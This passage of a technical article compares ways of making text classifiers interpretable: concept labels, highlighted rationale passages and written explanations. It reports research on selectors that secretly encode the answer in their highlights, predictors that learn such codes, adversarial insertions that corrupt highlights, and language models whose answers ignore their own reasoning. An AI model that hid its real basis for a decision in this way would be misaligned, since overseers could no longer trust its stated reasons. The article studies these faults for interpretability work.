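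The size of each improvement depends largely on how strong the shortcut was and how completely the test reversed it, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The bottleneck results in the table also come from the more favourable cases. Across all six transfers between depression datasets, bottlenecks raise the average AUC only from 0.80 to 0.83, and for hate speech they bring no average improvement. The direct methods have more consistent results on text, at least where researchers know the shortcut or can find it automatically.

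A developer's existing knowledge may matter more than the average result. Retraining on balanced groups requires knowing which feature to balance. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no access to the training data but still requires a known shortcut. The method rewrites each text with different values of the shortcut and combines the predictions. For the comment moderator, that could mean replacing "Norwick" with several other clubs and averaging the results, which works only if the rewriting preserves the rest of the comment's meaning. A bottleneck instead requires a list of good reasons. In the depression study, such a list helped even though nobody had identified the shortcut in TRT.

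The two approaches can also be combined, as in CBDebug, which reweights a bottleneck's training data after a person has removed the bad labels. A developer with annotated comments from two sites could apply the invariance penalty earlier, when training the insult detector itself. If group names are more strongly associated with insults on one site than on the other, the penalty would discourage the detector from using them, which the bottleneck alone does not do.

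## Highlighted passages and written explanations as the intermediate step

Labels are one of several readable steps that developers can put between a text and a decision. Some classifiers cut the text down to a short passage and decide from it. Others write an explanation in ordinary sentences and then answer. With either design, developers don't have to choose and annotate a list of labels. But the doubts behind premises 1 and 2 remain, because the decision may still depend on the text in ways that bypass the readable step, and the step may carry information that a reader doesn't notice.

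### Selecting a passage

A passage-selecting classifier has two parts. A *selector* chooses which words or sentences to keep, and a *predictor* makes the decision from those alone. The research literature calls the kept text a "rationale". If $m_t$ is 1 when the selector keeps word $t$ and 0 when it drops it, the design is

$$x \;\longrightarrow\; z = m(x)\odot x \;\longrightarrow\; \hat y = p(z)$$

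where $\odot$ multiplies each word's vector by its 1 or 0. From "You lot from Norwick should keep quiet before somebody makes you", a good selector might keep "before somebody makes you", and a human moderator would see those four words highlighted.

Few datasets include human highlights, so developers usually train both parts together on the decision loss. They add a penalty to stop the selector from keeping everything. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, use a common version, in which $n$ is the number of words in the text and $k$ the target share of words to keep:

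$$\lambda_1\left|\frac{\sum_t m_t}{n} - k\right| + \lambda_2\sum_{t}\left|m_t - m_{t-1}\right|$$

The second sum counts the places where a selection starts or stops. Keeping three neighbouring words in the middle of a comment adds 2, while keeping three scattered words adds 6.

The dropped words never reach the predictor, but they can still affect the decision because the selector reads the whole text before choosing which words to keep. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a hidden end-to-end classifier first labels a review as positive or negative. The selector then keeps the first word if the label is positive and the first two if it is negative, so the predictor only has to count words. In a less obvious version, the selector keeps the three most positive words for a positive label and the three most negative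 for a negative label. For a mixed review, readers would see convincing evidence for whichever label the hidden classifier had already chosen.

According to *This Reads Like That* (2023), Jacovi and Goldberg warned of two problems with highlighted passages. A passage can encode the answer, which they call a "Trojan explanation", or the selector can determine the decision by choosing strongly one-sided words. They suggest predicting from the full text first and then looking for a passage that is enough to produce the same prediction. The passage is then openly chosen after the prediction, so it is no longer an intermediate step.

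### Codes that arise in training

Joint training can produce such a code without anyone designing it. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the selector kept only a full stop from a beer review with a positive rating for appearance, and the predictor still classified the review correctly. If the selector happens to choose full stops more often in positive reviews, the predictor can learn that a full stop means "positive", which rewards the selector for choosing them again. The selector and predictor can create this shortcut even if full stops don't predict the rating in the original data.

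The researchers admit that they picked this example for effect. In another experiment, the selector kept about 10 percent of each review without regard to the rating. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58 percent accurate on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised fragments of the training data, which is a different fault from learning a code shared with the selector.

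One remedy adds a second selector that searches for passages the predictor misclassifies, such as a full stop from a negative review. The predictor then learns to treat such passages as equally likely to be positive or negative. On reviews of beer appearance, with about 10 percent of the words kept, this raised the F1 score for overlap with human highlights from 48.8 to 57.8 and accuracy from 79.7 to 82.8 percent.

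Selections can also be hard to understand even when there is no evidence of a code. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews with close synonyms, such as "use" with "usage", and looked only at cases where the model's prediction stayed the same. The selected words changed in 34 percent of cases for one model and 23 percent for another. In the less stable model, more than 70 percent of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match selections to the original and reworded sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, close to the 40 expected from guessing.

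### Inserting a misleading sentence

If the selector drops irrelevant text, adding such text should change the predictions less. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by inserting a sentence that should not affect the answer, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive review of a beer. The study compared a BERT model that reads the full text with two BERT-based designs that select passages, VIB and SPECTRA. Each table cell shows the score before and after the insertion, averaged over insertions at the start and end of the text. Scores are percent accuracy, except for SQuAD, which uses F1.

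| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC (yes-or-no questions) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a text) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

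Chen and colleagues summarise the results by saying that the selecting models' scores drop by less than 10 percent in many cases, compared with 11 to 27 percent for full-text models, although individual results vary more widely than that. They conclude that selection improves robustness on four of the five tasks. The scores after the insertion are less encouraging for selection. Both selecting models are far ahead on beer, and VIB leads by about 5 points on fact checking, but all three models end up within a point of each other on MultiRC. On SQuAD the full-text model remains the best even after its larger drop, because it started much higher.

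The hotel reviews show why selection can fail. When the researchers inserted a sentence calling a car "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5 percent of the time. It had apparently learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. With "old" and "new", it selected the adjective half the time. Once VIB selects such a word, its predictor may do worse than a full-text model because it doesn't receive the surrounding words that show the sentence is about a car.

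Training selectors on human highlights did not protect them against misleading insertions. The researchers report that scores dropped 4 to 10 points more for selectors trained on highlights than for those trained without them. The drop again overstates the difference, because the selectors trained on highlights started from higher scores. On SQuAD, VIB fell from 86.5 to 56.5 with highlights and from 77.1 to the same 56.5 without them. On the two other tasks with highlights, the two versions' scores after the insertion differed by about a point or less. Training on highlights therefore made the selectors better at finding the right sentence, which improved performance on ordinary texts, but no better at leaving out the wrong one.

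*Augmented rationale training*, which teaches the selector what to leave out, worked better. It inserts two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalises the selector for keeping them. On fact checking, VIB's accuracy after the misleading insertion rose from 82.6 to 87.0 percent, almost its level on unaltered texts, and the accuracy of the version trained with highlights rose from 81.4 to 86.1 percent. VIB kept the relevant sentence and dropped the misleading one in 65 percent of cases, up from 32 percent. On MultiRC, both versions gained about 2 points. The Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the test insertions, so the selectors seem to have learned a fairly general ability to ignore text that doesn't belong.

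The highlighted passage can change even when the decision doesn't. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, inserted text chosen to change the selection without changing the prediction. In one test of SPECTRA on beer reviews, accuracy changed by about half a point, but the overlap with human highlights fell from 38.6 to 26.9, and the selector picked about half of the inserted words, which were meaningless. It also kept 58 percent of the words it had chosen before, so the predictor may still have had enough real evidence. But a person checking the highlights would see a correct decision with nonsense among the reasons given for it. Neither training on human highlights nor using stronger language models prevented this.

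### Writing an explanation and then answering

Language models can write their reasons as ordinary sentences before they classify a text. This is easy to set up, since it takes only an instruction in the prompt, but free text is usually a much weaker bottleneck than a list of labels. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, write the two steps as

$$z \sim p_\theta(z\mid x), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(y\mid x, z)$$

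The model receives the text $x$ in the second step as well as the first, so it can ignore the explanation $z$ and answer from the text, which makes the text a side channel. The explanation may also fail to determine an answer. For example, "The comment tells rival fans to keep quiet" could precede either "toxic" or "not toxic", so the answer must depend on something other than the explanation.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model uses its explanation. Guo and colleagues compared ten language models on five text classification datasets and found that ordinary step-by-step reasoning typically improved the larger models by 1 to 3 percent. Some of the more elaborate methods produced 10 to 100 times as many tokens with little or no further improvement in accuracy. If a model classifies almost as well without an explanation, it has a way to reach the answer without using one.

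Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, measured this by editing what the model had written. They used structured explanations, such as a checklist of yes-or-no answers, on tasks where a fixed rule $C$ turns the structure into a decision. For example, a model grading a chemistry answer marks six to eight rubric items as true or false, and the weights of the true items add up to the grade. They either corrected a wrong structure or changed a correct one so that it implied a different decision. They then gave the model the edited structure with the original text and asked for a new decision.

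With $\hat m_i$ and $\hat y_i$ for the model's own structure and decision, and $m_i^\star$ and $\hat y_i^\star$ for the edited structure and the new decision, the strictest score is

$$F_{\text{strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[C(\hat m_i)=\hat y_i \ \text{ and } \ C(m_i^\star)=\hat y_i^\star\big]$$

The table gives percentages averaged over the twelve language models in the study.

| Task | Decision matches the model's own structure | Decision matches the edited structure | Both |
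|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| Checking claims | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| Checking statements against a table | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| Predicting a program's output | 46 | 30 | 23 |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which is about 18 points or more on three of the four tasks. Part of that gap would appear even in a model that always used its checklist. If such a model applied the rule wrongly 30 percent of the time, at random, it would score 70 in the first column, 70 in the second and 49 in the third. The difference between the first two columns is therefore a better measure of whether models ignore edits. It is 15 points for checking claims and 16 for predicting program output, but only 5 for grading.

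This pattern makes sense if models bypass the structure when they can solve the task without it. The models checked claims with an average accuracy of 82 percent without writing a checklist, whereas grades are hard to guess without adding up the rubric. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, shows the clearest sign of bypassing. Its predictions of program output matched its own step-by-step trace 74 percent of the time but an edited trace only 17 percent of the time, presumably because it could work out the answer from the program itself. Rejecting a false trace is sensible, but it means that the trace didn't determine the answer.

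The models were generally more likely to follow an edit to their reasons that introduced an error than one that fixed an error, which may be partly because the texts a model misreads are harder to begin with. Telling the models that someone might have edited the structure, and that it took priority, had small and inconsistent effects. Further training on answers that followed the edits helped on some tasks. On claims, however, it did not make one model, Qwen3-8B, easier to correct. The strict score went from 31 to 29, even though the model's accuracy rose from 63 to 92 percent and its agreement with its own checklist rose from 72 to 93.

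The most effective change was to have a separate tool make the final decision instead of the language model. Eight of the models passed their checklist or other structure to the tool, which applied the rule. The gap then fell below 3 points in most cases, though two small models still made many mistakes in copying the rubric. This is in effect a bottleneck classifier with a language model as its label detector and a fixed rule as its decision layer. It removes both arithmetic mistakes and the chance to bypass the checklist, so the improvement doesn't show which caused more of the gap.

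These were open models, mostly small, and the researchers switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning. Newer models may follow edits more reliably, but the program task suggests that greater ability can also make the written steps less necessary. In *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, Yamaguchi (2026) tries to make answers depend more on the explanation without retraining the model. The method compares the probability of each next word with and without the explanation, and favours words that the explanation makes more likely. It raised accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks, and tests that swapped in correct or random explanations showed that answers did depend more on the explanation. The model still receives the original question, so it can still use that side channel, although it relies on it less.

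### Hiding the text from the second model

In a pipeline, one model writes the explanation and another decides from the explanation alone, so the second model cannot use the original text directly. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built one for natural language inference in *e-SNLI*, using explanations that online workers had written for the pairs in SNLI. The pipeline classified 81.7 percent of the test pairs correctly. A model that decided first and then explained its decision got 84.0 percent, about 2 points more.

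The pipeline also wrote better explanations. When the researchers checked the first 100 test pairs by hand, they scored its explanations 64 percent correct, compared with 35 percent for the model that explained its labels afterwards. The pipeline's labels were correct more often than its explanations, so some of its correct labels must have been based on explanations that were partly or wholly wrong.

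The wording of an explanation can reveal the answer even when its content doesn't. Workers often wrote that "just because" one thing is true "doesn't mean" another is when the premise left the hypothesis open, and used "implies" when the premise entailed the hypothesis. The researchers had 11 percent of the explanations rewritten for following such templates too closely, but a model that received only the human explanations still identified the category 96.8 percent of the time. A model that writes explanations for a second model could therefore decide by a shortcut and pass on its decision by choosing between "implies" and "doesn't mean".

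A purely factual explanation has the opposite problem, because it can fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park". The second model therefore can't infer the label from the explanation. An explanation has to indicate one answer for the pipeline to work, but the more directly it does so, the less a reader can tell whether the stated reasons led to that answer.

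*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a test for whether an explanation gives away a model's answer. A second model tries to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and if it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. The paper adds that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad. In a pipeline that decides from the explanation alone, every successful explanation leaks by this definition, so the test can't distinguish a good argument from a restatement of the answer. Telling them apart requires reading the explanation, or rewording it without changing its content and checking whether the decision stays the same.

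### How labels, passages and explanations compare

All three kinds of intermediate step can guarantee that the text affects the decision only through what the step passes on, but only if developers withhold the text from the final stage. If the step selects a passage, the predictor must also process the selected words from scratch. The hybrid built by Bailleux and colleagues selects a passage, maps it to labels and decides from the labels, which in principle shows both where the evidence is and what it means. But it takes the selected words' vectors from a language model that has already read the entire text, so the vector for "somebody" can contain information from words that the selector dropped. An optional connection also passes the language model's output directly to the final stage. Selecting a passage first also didn't ensure that every label was specific. One label was almost equally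 active for every aspect of the restaurant reviews, and the researchers suspect that it measures general sentiment.

The three steps differ more in how much they can hide. A yes-or-no decision needs only one bit, and 20 hard labels can hold at most 20. A selector that keeps any 20 words out of 100, or a writer that produces ten words from a vocabulary of 12,000, has far more room:

$$\log_2\binom{100}{20} \approx 69 \text{ bits}, \qquad 10\,\log_2 12{,}000 \approx 136 \text{ bits}$$

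Any sensible passage or explanation would fall well below these upper limits. If the selector must keep a single unbroken block of 20 words, it has only 81 choices, or about 6 bits. That is a good reason to require unbroken passages, although 6 bits are still enough to encode the decision. The 20-bit limit on hard labels doesn't apply to soft labels.

A highlighted passage can be more useful than a label for exposing a shortcut. If the insult detector relies on the name Norwick, its user sees only "insult: yes", whereas a selector that relies on the name will probably highlight it. Highlighting the name doesn't prevent the shortcut, because the decision loss still rewards the selector for choosing it. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) describes this risk for selectors trained without human highlights and says that human highlights should reduce it. The tests by Chen and colleagues don't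 establish whether they do, because they inserted distractions into the test texts and did not reverse a coincidental pattern from the training data. For labels, the depression study found a clear benefit mainly where the training data probably contained a strong shortcut.

Some of the evidence on written explanations comes from models that explain their answer only after giving it, so it shows the effect of learning from explanations, not of deciding from them. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six small language models this way. On natural language inference, learning to explain made several of the models less reliant on shortcuts when they had few training examples, but it tended to do harm when they had many. Two of the six did worse on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut, whatever the amount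 of data.

More hopefully, Camburu and colleagues found that a model given only the hypothesis, which had to rely on accidental clues, got 66 of 100 labels right but scored only about 7 out of 100 for its explanations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since guessing gets a third of the labels right and almost no explanations. Still, it suggests that a shortcut that produces the right label often can't produce a correct explanation. That helps only if someone checks the explanations, because the second model in a pipeline can produce the right label from a wrong explanation.
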